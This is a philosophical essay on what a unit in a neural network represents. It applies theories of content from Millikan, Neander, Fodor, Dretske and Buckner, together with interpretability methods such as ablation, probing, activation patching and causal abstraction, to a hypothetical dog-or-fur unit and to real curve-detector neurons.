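Frogs snap at flies. As Baker and colleagues describe, researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain called the optic tectum responds to moving dark spots and controls the snapping. The frog also snaps at things that aren't food, such as a small dark pellet rolled past it. We know the causes and effects of this activity in the tectum fairly well, but philosophers still disagree about whether it represents food or small moving objects.

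On Millikan's theory the content is something like "frog food". The consumer is the system that snaps, swallows and digests, and it has helped frogs survive only when what they swallowed fed them. Flies are small and dark, which helps to explain why the state occurs, but their size and colour didn't nourish the frogs. Shea's requirement seems to lead to the same content if the task is getting food, since darkness helps the frog to eat only because dark moving specks tend to be edible.

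Karen Neander disagreed. She argued that a perceptual state represents what the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to. The frog's visual system responds to size, contrast and motion. It can't respond to nutritional value, which makes no difference to what reaches the eye. So on her view, the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. The function still comes from evolution, because responding to such things helped frogs feed.

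The two theories, along with the intermediate suggestion "fly", give different verdicts on the same snaps:

| Content | Ordinary fly | Pellet | Poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Fly | correct | wrong | correct |
| Small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct | correct |

Neander has a good case about the pellet, because a frog that snaps at one has nothing wrong with its visual system, and a biologist explaining how it catches prey will talk about size and movement. Neander's theory still allows for error, since brain damage could make the state occur when nothing small and dark is moving. Millikan's side also has a good case. A frog that fills its stomach with pellets has clearly failed at something, and we can't identify that failure if the state represents only a "small, dark, moving thing".

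More experiments on frogs may not settle what the state represents. Baker and colleagues discuss studies in which frogs supposedly hunt cardboard cut-outs that share only the general shape and movement of a worm. Neander could cite this as evidence for the content she proposes, since it suggests that prey-catching uses only the features that cut-outs and worms share. But someone who thinks the state represents food would also expect the frog to snap, because it mistakes the cut-out for food.

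Buckner mentions a possible compromise from the philosopher Mark Rowlands, who argues that many of these disputes confuse the functions of an animal's parts with those of the whole animal. A group of cells might have the function of detecting edges or moving spots, while the animal's function is to find food. This explains why both descriptions seem right, but not which function settles the content of a state that belongs to the visual system and also guides the animal.

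### Silencing U

Now connect U to an output. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the network answers "yes" when U fires and "no" when it doesn't, so that the output just copies U. Silencing U makes the network answer "no" to all thousand pictures. We can score its answers against any concept we like:

| Scored against | Correct with U intact | Correct with U silenced | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
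| Dog | 990 | 800 | 190 |
| Fur | 900 | 710 | 190 |
| Furry dog | 1,000 | 810 | 190 |
| Collar | 1,000 | 810 | 190 |

The loss is 190 pictures every time, because silencing U can only make a difference where U would have fired, and each of those 190 pictures shows a dog, fur, a furry dog and a collar. One investigator might report that she removed the network's information about dogs and that its performance on dogs fell by 19 percentage points, and her colleague could report the same about fur.

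Mutual information doesn't help the investigator either. A unit stuck at zero has no entropy, so its mutual information with everything is zero. Silencing U therefore removes both the 0.644 bits about "dog" and the 0.432 bits about "fur", and the investigator can't remove only one of them.

The same holds in a network with a more complicated output. Write g for the later layers and r(x) for the activations of the other units in U's layer on picture x. The effect of silencing U on that picture is

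effect(x) = g(U(x), r(x)) − g(0, r(x))

No concept appears in this formula. The investigator adds one afterwards, when she sorts the pictures into groups and gives the effect a name.

Hu and colleagues argue that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. They also caution that the size of an effect can be misleading. When experimenters temporarily silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but if they permanently destroy the region, the bird recovers. The sudden silence disrupts other circuits, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself contributes. In language models, an intervention can instead understate a component's contribution. When researchers remove attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss.

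Baker and colleagues add that not every effect on behaviour comes from a state's content. A stroke might stop a frog from catching prey, but this wouldn't show that the damaged tissue represented flies. If stimulating a few neurons made the frog snap as though a worm were there, that would be better evidence of what those neurons represent.

The equivalent for U is to force it to fire. If U fires at every picture, the network answers "yes" a thousand times. That is right for 200 pictures if the question is about dogs and for 290 if it is about fur, simply because 200 of the pictures contain dogs and 290 contain fur. The network gives the same answers in both cases, and how many are correct depends on which question it was supposed to answer.

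### Adding a task

Suppose the network's task is to say whether there is a dog. Copying U is then right 99% of the time, compared with 90% if the task were to say whether there is fur. These are the same decoding accuracies as before, but the task now gives a reason to care about one of them. The answer also stays the same in the swapped collection, where "fur" gets the higher score, because the network's task is still to find dogs, even though it does so less accurately.

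A proposed content should also help explain how the network succeeds and where it fails. For each proposed content, the next table compares U's correctness with the correctness of the network's answers about dogs in the original collection.

| Proposed content | Both right | Both wrong | U right, answer wrong | U wrong, answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 990 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 890 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
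| Furry dog | 990 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Collar | 990 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The network's task gives us a good reason to reject "fur" as what U represents. If U represents fur, it makes a mistake on the 100 furry things that aren't dogs, and the network gets all of those pictures right because of that mistake. If U became a perfect fur detector, the network's accuracy would drop from 99% to 89%. It would be strange to explain how the network finds dogs by saying that U represents fur, when the network's success depends on U being wrong about fur.

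The task also rules out several rival interpretations that mutual information cannot. Unit V is silent exactly when U fires, so the two have the same mutual information with the presence of a dog. But a network that detects dogs must treat them differently, answering "dog" when U fires and when V is silent, and an investigator can see this difference in the connections to later layers.

The way later layers use U also rules out "furry dog or steam train" as its content, even though the collection has no steam trains. If U fired at a steam train, the network would answer "dog" and be wrong. For a similar reason, U doesn't represent collars, at least on theories that start from the consumer. The answer "dog" is wrong for a cat in a collar, and collars help the network find dogs only because dogs wear them. In Shea's terms, the information about collars doesn't directly explain the network's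 success.

"Furry dog" is harder to rule out. It explains the same 990 successes as "dog", because every furry dog is a dog, and U is correctly inactive on the 800 pictures without a dog under both descriptions. The two descriptions differ only on the ten dogs with no visible fur. If U represents dogs, it missed those ten, but if it represents furry dogs, the error lies in the later step that treats "no furry dog" as "no dog". Baker and colleagues would call that *misuse*, where a state carries good information and the rest of the system handles it wrongly.

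Someone who follows Millikan can argue that U represents dogs. When U fires, the network answers "dog", and that answer is right as long as there is a dog, with or without visible fur. Forcing U to fire for one of the ten dogs without visible fur would correct the network's mistake. Fur only helps the earlier layers recognise the dog, just as a fly's darkness only helps the frog find food.

Someone who follows Neander would look at the earlier layers instead. Those layers make U fire at furry dogs, and perhaps at anything that looks enough like one, including a plush toy. So "furry dog", or "thing that looks like a furry dog", describes what they respond to. "Collar" would also be a serious candidate on this view if training had adjusted the earlier layers to detect collars because collars picked out the right pictures, even if "collar" is useless as a description of what the answer "dog"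 needs.

Two people could agree about every weight and the result of every ablation, yet still disagree about whether the causes of unit U's firing or the purpose of its effects should determine what U represents. Silencing U doesn't help resolve that disagreement.

In some networks, the way later layers use U favours reading it as "furry dog" rather than "dog". Suppose we add a unit W that fires only for the ten dogs without visible fur, and the network answers "dog" when either U or W fires. The network now gets all thousand pictures right. If U still represents dogs, it makes ten mistakes, none of which changes the network's answer, because W fires each time. It seems much better to say that U detects the furry dogs and W detects the rest. So a claim that U represents dogs depends partly on what the network does when U doesn't fire, and an investigator who records only U's effect when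 it fires would miss this.

### Where the task comes from

The case for "dog" over "fur" assumed that the task was to find dogs, but we can't tell that from U's activation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant if the rat's task is to navigate the maze, but it may matter a great deal if the task is to find food by any available route, because it shows where the rat could climb out.

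The most obvious source of a network's functions is training, but training rewards agreement with the labels, and annotators make mistakes. If they labelled some plush toys as dogs, the network did well in training by classifying those toys as dogs. "Something an annotator would call a dog" would then explain its training record better than "dog" does. The designers no doubt wanted it to find dogs, and Shea allows functions to come from design as well as learning. Where the two conflict, someone has to decide which counts for the explanation at hand.

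Suppose we train one network on the original collection to answer whether there is a dog, and another on the swapped collection to answer whether there is fur. Copying U gives the right answer 99% of the time in both cases, so the two networks could in principle end up with exactly the same weights. If a unit's training history helps determine what it represents, then U arguably represents dogs in the first network and fur in the second. Ablation could not reveal this difference, because every intervention would have the same effect on both networks.

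The example is artificial, since real training is very unlikely to produce identical weights. Investigators also usually know what the output labels mean. They know much less about a unit in the middle of a large network, whose consumer may be another unit that nobody has labelled. Baker and colleagues point out that the user of a representation could be the next stage of processing, the whole system, or even someone outside it. If the next layer is U's consumer, investigators have to work out that layer's task before they can say what U's firing is supposed to help it do.

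Even if the task is well defined, U might represent "undetached dog-part" instead of "dog". A network that used U to find dogs would do exactly as well at finding undetached dog-parts, so its successes could not favour "dog".

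## Does a unit's response to altered inputs settle what it is about?

Instead of changing the network, as ablation does, an investigator can change the pictures. In the collection where all and only the furry dogs wear collars, U's firing fits "furry dog" and "collar" equally well. If she makes pictures in which dogs, fur and collars vary independently, she can see which of them U responds to. The corresponding proposal about content is that a unit is about the property it would still be linked to if the properties that usually accompany that property were missing.

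### Pulling dogs, fur and collars apart

Suppose she tries four new kinds of picture:

| Test picture | Dog | Fur | Collar | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaved dog in a collar | yes | no | yes | silent |
| Fur rug | no | yes | no | silent |
| Furry dog without a collar | yes | yes | no | fires |
| Cat in a collar | no | yes | yes | silent |

U is silent at the shaved dog and at the furry rug, so neither a dog nor fur is enough on its own to make it fire. A collar is neither necessary nor sufficient, because U fires at a picture without one and stays silent at two pictures with one. The description "furry dog" fits U's responses in all four rows.

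She could make 50 pictures of each of the eight combinations of dog, fur and collar, including a collar lying on a table. U then fires on 100 of the 400 pictures, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. "Furry dog" has 0.811 bits of mutual information with U, and "dog" and "fur" have 0.311 each. "Collar" has none, because U fires on a quarter of the pictures with a collar and a quarter of those without. With the earlier pictures, "collar" and "furry dog" each had 0.701 bits. The new scores still depend on the choice of pictures, but she has now chosen them so that none of the three properties predicts another.

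Pictures generated from a label, like those in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, don't by themselves separate a concept from the features that often appear with it. An image generator prompted for furry dogs may well put collars on most of them.

Shaving a dog also exposes its skin and changes its outline, so U's failure to fire shows only that something about the shaved dog made a difference. "Furry dog" may also be the wrong label. A picture of a shaved dog lying on a fur rug contains a dog and fur but no furry dog, so if U fired at it, the label would need to change again.

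### A neuron that responds to curves

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, ran tests like these on an actual network. They studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and concentrated on one called 3b:379. Nobody had trained the network to find curves, but the researchers suspected these neurons did.

Many of the photographs that most strongly activated neuron 3b:379 showed clocks. To check whether it was a clock detector, researchers took a particular photograph and multiplied the previous layer's activations by the neuron's weights to find how much each earlier neuron contributed. They then generated images of the contributing features. The images showed curves, which is evidence against "clock" as a description of what activates the neuron.

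Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The groups corresponded fairly well to different levels of activation. But clear curves are rare in photographs, and most of the neuron's firing is weak. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation.

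They then drew their own curves to vary one property at a time. The unit's activation depended heavily on orientation and hardly at all on colour or brightness. The drawings that activated it most raised its activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

The neuron also responded a little to straight edges at the right angle, so perhaps it would respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew pairs of lines meeting at a corner and varied the angle and orientation. The neuron responded most when the corner came closest to the shape of its preferred curve, and more strongly still as they rounded the corner off. This is good evidence against the orientation explanation, although the researchers acknowledge that they could not draw every possible shape.

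Cammarata and colleagues also found that the neuron responds more strongly to curves with short lines sticking out at right angles, like the marks around a clock face. They consider several explanations: many curves in the modern world have such lines, the lines might help the network detect fur, or the stronger response might be a side effect of how the network computes curves. The lines might have something to do with what the neuron is about if the stronger response is there because it is useful, but presumably not if it is a side effect. The neuron's responses are the same in both cases, so they don't settle whether the lines are part of what it is about.

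Cammarata and colleagues suggest that the other 45% are labelling mistakes or noisy images that make the neuron "misfire". They may well be right, but a neuron can misfire only if there is something it is supposed to fire at, and its responses alone don't show what that is.

### A picture with no dog in it

Now suppose a program searches for images that fire U, and finds a swirl of brown and black strokes with no dog in it. Call the set of all pictures that fire U "T", so that

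U fires at x if and only if x is in T

If U is about whatever belongs to T, then it is correct to fire at the swirl and correct to stay silent at the shaved dog, so it can never be wrong. If some of the pictures in T are mistakes, then T has to be divided into correct firings and false alarms, but we can't use U's activation to divide it because the activation is 1 for every picture in T. Testing more pictures would help us learn what is in T, but not where to divide it.

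The same is true when U doesn't respond. If U is about dogs but detects them by their fur, it has just missed the shaved dogs, and the tests haven't ruled out that it is about dogs.

This is the disjunction problem again, which arises for causal theories of mental content. These theories start from the idea that a mental symbol means dogs because dogs cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the best-known form of the problem comes from a 1984 essay by the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

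Boghossian points out in *Naturalizing Content* that these theories also have trouble with cases where no one makes a mistake. For example, thinking about platypuses might lead someone to think about cows, but the resulting thought is about cows, not about thoughts of platypuses.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for interpretability researchers, applies the problem to neural networks. In its example, a direction in a network's activity stands for horses but is sometimes active for a cow at night. The direction has only one meaning, and its response to the cow is an error, but an investigator who expects a horse representation to be active only for horses would conclude that it has several unrelated meanings. An investigator who is fond of the label "horse" can just as easily make the opposite mistake and protect it from any evidence by calling the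 other firings errors.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* makes a similar point about research that compares how different networks arrange the same inputs. Two networks may arrange them very similarly, but the similarity doesn't show which responses are correct and which are errors.

Some causal theories appeal to normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. They could exclude the swirl because nobody would come across it in normal circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fodor's objections to this approach. If only dogs cause the symbol in good light, the theory must explain why the symbol doesn't mean "dog in good light". Even if it means "dog" in good light, the theory must also explain why it means the same thing in bad light, where foxes cause it as well.

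The test pictures for U, shaved dogs and collars on tables, aren't normal either. If strange pictures don't count, we lose much of the evidence from the tests. If "normal" means the pictures the network receives in use, and all the furry dogs in them wear collars, then we again can't tell whether U represents "collar" or "furry dog".

### Dretske's learning period

Dretske answered in 1981 that a state gets its content while the system is learning. During that time, a teacher makes sure that the state occurs only with dogs, in good conditions, and keeps foxes and stuffed toys away. If anything else triggers the state after learning ends, that is an error. The swirl wasn't among U's training pictures, so on this theory U's response to it is an error.

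Fodor objected that no principled line separates learning from having learned. People go on correcting their use of a word for years. The objection seems weaker for a network, since training ends when developers stop updating the weights. They sometimes start training again on new data, but at any moment it is clear whether the weights are changing.

Another of Fodor's objections is harder to answer. If the learner had seen a fox just before the end of the learning period, the fox would have triggered the state too. So perhaps the learner acquired a state for "dog or fox", and the teacher just never showed it a fox. The theory can't appeal to the teacher's intention to teach "dog", because it is supposed to explain how thoughts get their content and so can't start from the content of the teacher's thoughts. An engineer can be less strict and assume that the annotators knew what a dog was,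 but the annotators were labelling pictures and had no intentions about U.

Sebastián and Artiga report in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* general agreement that adding a learning period probably doesn't save Dretske's theory. A learning period leaves too many candidates for what U represents, since "dog", "fur", "furry dog" and "collar" all met the theory's strict standard on the training pictures.

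The new pictures can't rule out any of these, because the investigator made them after training had ended. U's failure to fire at the fur rug doesn't count against "fur", since the theory requires fur to be present when U fires, not U to fire whenever fur is present. U's firing at a furry dog without a collar doesn't rule out "collar" either, because if U acquired that content in training, it is now wrongly representing a collar as being there. The theory allows for such errors by fixing content during the learning period, and for the same reason later tests can't settle what that content is.

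### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's answer was to compare a symbol's causes with each other. Foxes make people think "dog" only because dogs do. If dogs didn't have that effect, foxes wouldn't either, but dogs would still have it if people became better at recognising foxes. Fodor called this one-way relation *asymmetric dependence*. Lancaster University's course notes, *Fodor*, compare it to paging a person, which is possible only if the person has a name, though a person can have a name without anyone paging them.

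As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a symbol means "dog" if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that dogs cause the symbol.
- Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
- This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of what happened earlier.

The last condition is there because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating doesn't mean "food".

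Boghossian restates Fodor's theory in terms of possible worlds. For the symbol "cow" to refer to cows, there must be a world in which only cows cause the symbol, and that world must be closer to ours than any world in which something else causes it and cows don't. He argues that this undermines one of the theory's claimed advantages. Fodor had criticised his rivals for assuming circumstances in which only a symbol's referent can cause it, and on Boghossian's reading Fodor's theory needs such circumstances too.

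Other critics have looked for causes of a symbol that don't depend on the thing it represents. An electrode in the brain could trigger the "dog" symbol whether or not dogs could. Lookalikes are also a problem. Before chemists could tell the minerals jadeite and nephrite apart, people called both of them jade. Anything that stopped jadeite from causing the thought of jade would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa, so neither mineral's ability to cause the thought depended asymmetrically on the other's.

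The account may also be circular. On this account, foxes can cause a certain pattern of brain activity *only because* dogs can. The natural explanation for this dependence is that the pattern means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs. But that explanation relies on the pattern's meaning, which the dependence was supposed to explain.

The most important objection for U is that this theory also seems to favour contents close to the senses. Cows cause the thought "cow" only through sensory patterns, and those patterns would cause it even without a cow, so "cow" ought to mean one of those patterns. Fodor replied that there is no definite list of patterns for it to mean, because almost any smell or glimpse can make someone with the right background beliefs think of a cow. Boghossian has doubts about this reply but accepts it for the sake of argument.

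### What could depend on what, if the weights are fixed?

Fodor wrote about minds, so applying his theory to U is an extrapolation, and his reply about sensory patterns doesn't seem to apply to U. The weights determine which pixel patterns fire U, and each pixel can take only a finite number of values, so the list of those patterns is finite, though very long. U has no background beliefs that could add to it. Dogs fire U only by producing a pattern on the list, and those patterns fire U with or without a dog. The theory therefore seems to make U about T, the one content that U can't be wrong about.

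If we follow Boghossian and allow only things in the outside world as candidates, we have to say what it would mean for dogs to stop firing U. Suppose all dogs turned blue overnight, and U did not fire at blue dogs. The weights would be the same, so U would still fire at foxes and at the swirl. While the weights stay fixed, U's response to one picture never depends on its response to another, so there can be no asymmetric dependence between them.

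The other option is to imagine different weights. Boghossian's nearer and more distant worlds suggest doing this by comparing how much the weights would have to change. For example, a simplified U might receive two numbers from the previous layer, one for furry texture and one for a dog-like face. It adds them, each with a weight of 1, and fires if the total is at least 1.5.

| Picture | Furry texture | Dog-like face | Total |
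|---|---|---|---|
| Furry dog | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shaved dog | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fur rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fox | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Swirl | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Raising the threshold by a little over 0.1 is enough to stop U from firing at the fox while it still fires at the dog. Stopping it from firing at the dog while it still fires at the fox takes a much larger change, because the fox would need a higher total than the dog, and that is possible only if the weight on dog-like faces falls from 1 to below zero. So U's response to the fox depends on its response to the dog and not the reverse, which makes its firing at the fox an error, as Fodor would want.

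The swirl is a problem for this approach. If we raise the threshold by a little over 0.5, U stops firing at the dog but still fires at the swirl. For U to fire at the dog but not the swirl, the weights would have to add up to less than zero, because with these inputs the swirl's total is always one and a half times the dog's. By the same reasoning as before, U's response to the dog depends on its response to the swirl, so U is about swirls.

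The numbers are invented, but researchers deliberately generate images that excite a neuron more than any photograph does, and such images are fairly common. For this simple unit, asking what its response depends on is close to asking which picture produces the highest total. This is a version of the idea that a unit is about whatever excites it most.

Our conclusion might change if we could also adjust the earlier layers. A small change to the part that detects faces might stop it responding to swirls without affecting the response to dogs. But then what U is about would depend on which weights we allow ourselves to change and how we measure the size of a change. We can't make those choices on the basis of U's own responses.

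### Would retraining tell us?

Perhaps what U is about depends on what would have happened with different training data. Without dogs in the data, the network would probably not have developed a unit like U, so no such unit would fire at foxes or swirls. Without foxes, U would probably still fire at dogs much as it does now. On this view, U's response to dogs is fundamental and its response to the swirl is an error.

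But this is not what Fodor had in mind, because it makes the dependence a matter of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the case of someone who learns to apply a symbol to dogs only by observing foxes. Without the foxes, that person would never have applied the symbol to dogs, but we wouldn't want to say that the symbol means "fox". There is also a practical obstacle, because a network retrained from scratch may have no unit that corresponds to U, and the unit in U's old position may do something else.

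Continuing to train the existing network avoids having to find U again, and Buckner has a theory that gives the result some significance. In his view, a representation's content is whatever the system's own error correction would make the representation better at indicating, if it changed at all. His example is his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so nothing in her past determines whether her concept meant "cat" or "cat or tiger". But children reliably learn to correct this mistake, so he thinks her concept already meant "cat".

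Suppose developers continue training U's network on pictures of shaved dogs labelled "dog". If U starts to fire for them, that favours "dog", and its earlier failure to fire looks like a mistake that training corrected. If U doesn't change and another unit starts to fire for the shaved dogs, as unit W did for the dogs without visible fur, that favours "furry dog". This test seems to me more promising than listing more of U's present responses, because the two readings predict different results for it.

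Buckner also describes an experiment he ran on ravens with two colleagues. Ravens hide food, and they hide it differently when another raven is watching. Researchers disagreed about whether ravens represent *seeing* or only the direction of a rival's gaze, since the two had occurred together in every earlier experiment. The team first taught ravens to use a peephole to spy on food that a person was hiding. Then they let the ravens hide food beside an open peephole, with recorded raven noises coming from the other side and no raven in view. The ravens behaved as if another bird were watching them. There was no gaze to follow, so gaze direction can't explain the result. For Buckner, the most important point is that the ravens had started using a new cue for something they already represented.

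His theory is about whole animals, so applying it to a single unit is questionable. He also requires the system to detect its own errors. If a person supplies the right answers, as the annotators did for U's network, the network relies on that person's understanding to detect errors, which leaves unexplained what the theory was meant to explain. He denies this kind of content to a frog that never stops snapping at pellets. A network with fixed weights is like the frog in this respect, at least until someone resumes training.

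The result would also depend on the new data. If the developers added plush toys labelled "dog", U might start firing at plush toys, and we would hardly conclude that it had been about them all along. Buckner ties content to what the system would learn in its own environment, but for a network, somebody has to decide what that environment is.

Some units were never trained. *Curve Circuits (2021)* describes a small network whose curve neurons researchers built by hand after working out how InceptionV1 detects curves. The hand-built neurons respond to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations much as InceptionV1's trained neurons do. If a neuron's content depends on learning, the two sets of neurons could differ in content despite these similar responses, unless the builders' intentions can determine content in place of training.

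A reader's comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposes a standard of error that needs neither retraining nor a history. Suppose a cow at night activates an observer's horse neuron. If the observer confidently expects to see a horse when someone switches on a torch, the activation was a mistake. If the observer expects brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may be an accurate description of what the neuron means. The neuron fires at the same animals in both cases, and only the observer's predictions differ.

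## How can use and error be tested in an actual network?

On that proposal, whether an activation is an error depends on what the rest of the system goes on to do with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds tests around a similar idea. She wants to know how we could show that part of a language model represents a property of its input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. On her account, the part should carry information about the property, the model should use that information to perform its task, and the part should be able to get the property wrong. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of content, and she intends them to suit followers of both Millikan and Neander. (Shea's theory contains a version of all three.)

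### From criteria to interventions

Harding divides a network into two parts at some layer. For an input s, the earlier layers produce a list of numbers, the *activation vector* h(s), and the later layers turn it into an output. Z is the property being tested, and p_Z(s) gives the true probability of each of its possible values for that input. For example, if Z is the grammatical number of a sentence's subject and the subject is singular, p_Z(s) is 1 for "singular" and 0 for "plural".

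A *probe* g_Z is a decoder that reads h(s) and gives a probability for each value of Z. Harding counts it as successful if its average logarithmic loss on new inputs is below some threshold. Since

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss

a successful probe guarantees a certain amount of mutual information, so finding one is enough to meet the information criterion. U meets it for both "dog" and "fur" unless the threshold is very strict.

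To test for use, an investigator has to make the information about Z harder for the later layers to extract, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output gets worse. The later layers do arithmetic on the whole vector and have no labelled readout of Z, so nobody knows in advance how that arithmetic depends on Z. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins, considering all the successful ones that plausibly model how the later layers might read Z. She suggests, for instance, counting only linear probes, which start from a weighted sum of the activations, and only probes no larger than they need to be.

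An intervention a replaces h(s) with a(h(s)). It meets the *ablate condition* for Z if every plausible, successful probe for Z becomes less certain:

H(g_Z(a(h(s)))) > H(g_Z(h(s)))

It meets the *control condition* for another property Y if every plausible, successful probe for Y gives nearly the same probabilities as before:

D(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical:

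D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

An *ablate intervention* for Z meets the ablate condition for Z and the control condition for every other property. If it makes the output worse "in an expected way", Harding concludes that the network was using its information about Z on that input.

An anonymous referee gave Harding this example. A model continuing a sentence that begins "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an intervention removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the model should give each about 50%. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but it can still tell singular from plural. Harding would take this as a sign that the intervention had disturbed some other property, and so had failed the control condition.

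To test for error, the investigator pushes the probes towards a particular answer. A *modify intervention* moves every plausible, successful probe for Z closer to some chosen probabilities q,

D(q ‖ g_Z(a(h(s)))) < D(q ‖ g_Z(h(s)))

while again meeting the control condition for other properties. A *correct intervention* is the special case in which q is the truth, p_Z(s). If it improves the output in an expected way, h(s) misrepresented Z.

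Harding imagines applying this method to a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. She shifts the output of the part-of-speech probes towards "noun" and keeps the other probes' outputs the same. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the result supports her explanation. Silencing a unit could not have tested this explanation, because it removes all the information the unit carries.

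### Trying the tests on U

Harding's examples involve whole activation vectors, but we can apply her definitions to U by hand. In the original collection, the best probe for "dog" gives a probability of 1 when U fires and 0.012 when it doesn't. The best probe for "fur" gives 1 when U fires and 0.123 (100/810) when it doesn't. We can then show the network a picture of a furry dog and switch U from 1 to 0.

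| Probe | Estimate before | Estimate after | Uncertainty after (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.012 | 0.096 | 6.34 |
| Fur | 1 | 0.123 | 0.539 | 3.02 |

The uncertainty about "dog" rose from zero to 0.096 bits, so the switch barely meets the ablate condition for "dog". But it makes the probe for "fur" more than five times as uncertain as the probe for "dog", and the divergence for "fur" is 3.02 bits when it should be close to zero, so the control condition fails. It also fails by 6.34 bits if the aim is to remove "fur" and keep "dog".

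A cleverer intervention wouldn't help. U has only two values, so an investigator can either leave both estimates alone or change both. Even for a unit with graded activations, a linear probe's estimate rises or falls steadily with the activation u. If the estimate for "fur" stays exactly the same, then u has stayed the same, and so has the estimate for "dog":

g_fur(a(u)) = g_fur(u) ⇒ a(u) = u ⇒ g_dog(a(u)) = g_dog(u)

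If a probe levels off, changing the unit's activation can change the estimate for one concept without changing the other. Suppose every activation above 0.3 meant fur for certain, but only activations above 0.8 meant a dog. Lowering the unit from 1 to 0.5 would then change the estimate for "dog" and leave "fur" alone. U has no range of activations where this happens.

The test for error has the same problem. In the network that copies U, switching U on for a dog without visible fur corrects the answer and moves the estimate for "dog" from 0.012 to 1, the correct value. But it also moves the estimate for "fur" from 0.123 to 1, although the picture shows no fur, so we can't attribute the improvement to the change in "dog" alone. Without the control condition, we would conclude that U had misrepresented the picture as containing no dog.

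Even this flawed version of the test is evidence against "fur", as the network's task was, because correcting the estimate for "fur" on a furry thing that isn't a dog makes the network's answer wrong. The test doesn't distinguish "dog" from "furry dog", because the estimate for "furry dog" already matches the truth on every picture, so there is nothing to correct.

Activation vectors fare better because they leave room to move. Suppose a layer has two activations, x and y, and the linear probes use these scores:

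dog score = 2x + y

fur score = x + y

Lowering x by 1 and raising y by 1 reduces the dog score by 1 and leaves the fur score unchanged. With d activations, an investigator can generally hold d − 1 scores fixed while changing another, as long as that other score isn't a combination of the fixed ones. U has d = 1, so she generally can't change one score while holding a second fixed. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, the vector that passes from layer to layer has d = 768.

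Not every method makes use of that room. Harding discusses *iterative null space projection*, which repeatedly trains a linear probe for a property and deletes the part of the vector that the probe reads. When the properties outnumber the dimensions, the parts that different probes read are bound to overlap, so deleting one property can disturb the estimates for another. She suggests adjusting the vector in small steps instead, with a penalty for any change in the other probes' predictions:

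loss = error of the Z probe against the target + Σ λ_Y × change in the Y probe

The sum runs over the other properties, and λ_Y says how much each one matters.

A bigger vector doesn't help if all and only the furry dogs wear collars, because any probe that succeeds for "furry dog" also succeeds for "collar". Harding suggests running the test on inputs where one property occurs without the other, though she allows that some cases may be truly indeterminate. Moving to vectors also means that the test is no longer about U alone. If the test succeeds on the layer that contains U, it shows that the network uses that layer's information about dogs, but U may supply only part of that information.

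### Borrowing a state from another input

Instead of constructing a new vector, an investigator can run the network on a second input, record some of its activations, and copy them into a run on the first input. This is called an *interchange intervention*, or *activation patching*. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say what it takes for a network to carry out a particular algorithm.

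Their main example is a test that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees, the hierarchical equality task. Someone sees two pairs of objects, say a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether the relation within each pair is the same. Two diamonds and two smiling faces get the answer "yes", because both pairs match. Two different shapes and two different faces also get "yes", because neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

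- B₁ is 1 if the shapes match, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the faces match, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂, and "no" otherwise.

A network might get the right answers in some other way. To find out, the investigator first has to guess which activations play the part of B₂. She then chooses two inputs like these:

| | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input: two diamonds, a smile and a frown | 1 | 0 | no |
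| Second input: a diamond and a square, two smiles | 0 | 1 | no |
| First input with B₂ from the second | 1 | 1 | yes |

The network answers "no" to both inputs. If a researcher copies only the suspected B₂ activations from the second run into the first and the network then answers "yes", that matches the algorithm's prediction. It would be hard to explain the result as a copy of the second input's answer, because that answer was also "no". The share of such trials that produce the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

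If the predictions hold for all the relevant interventions, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Geiger and colleagues write this as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

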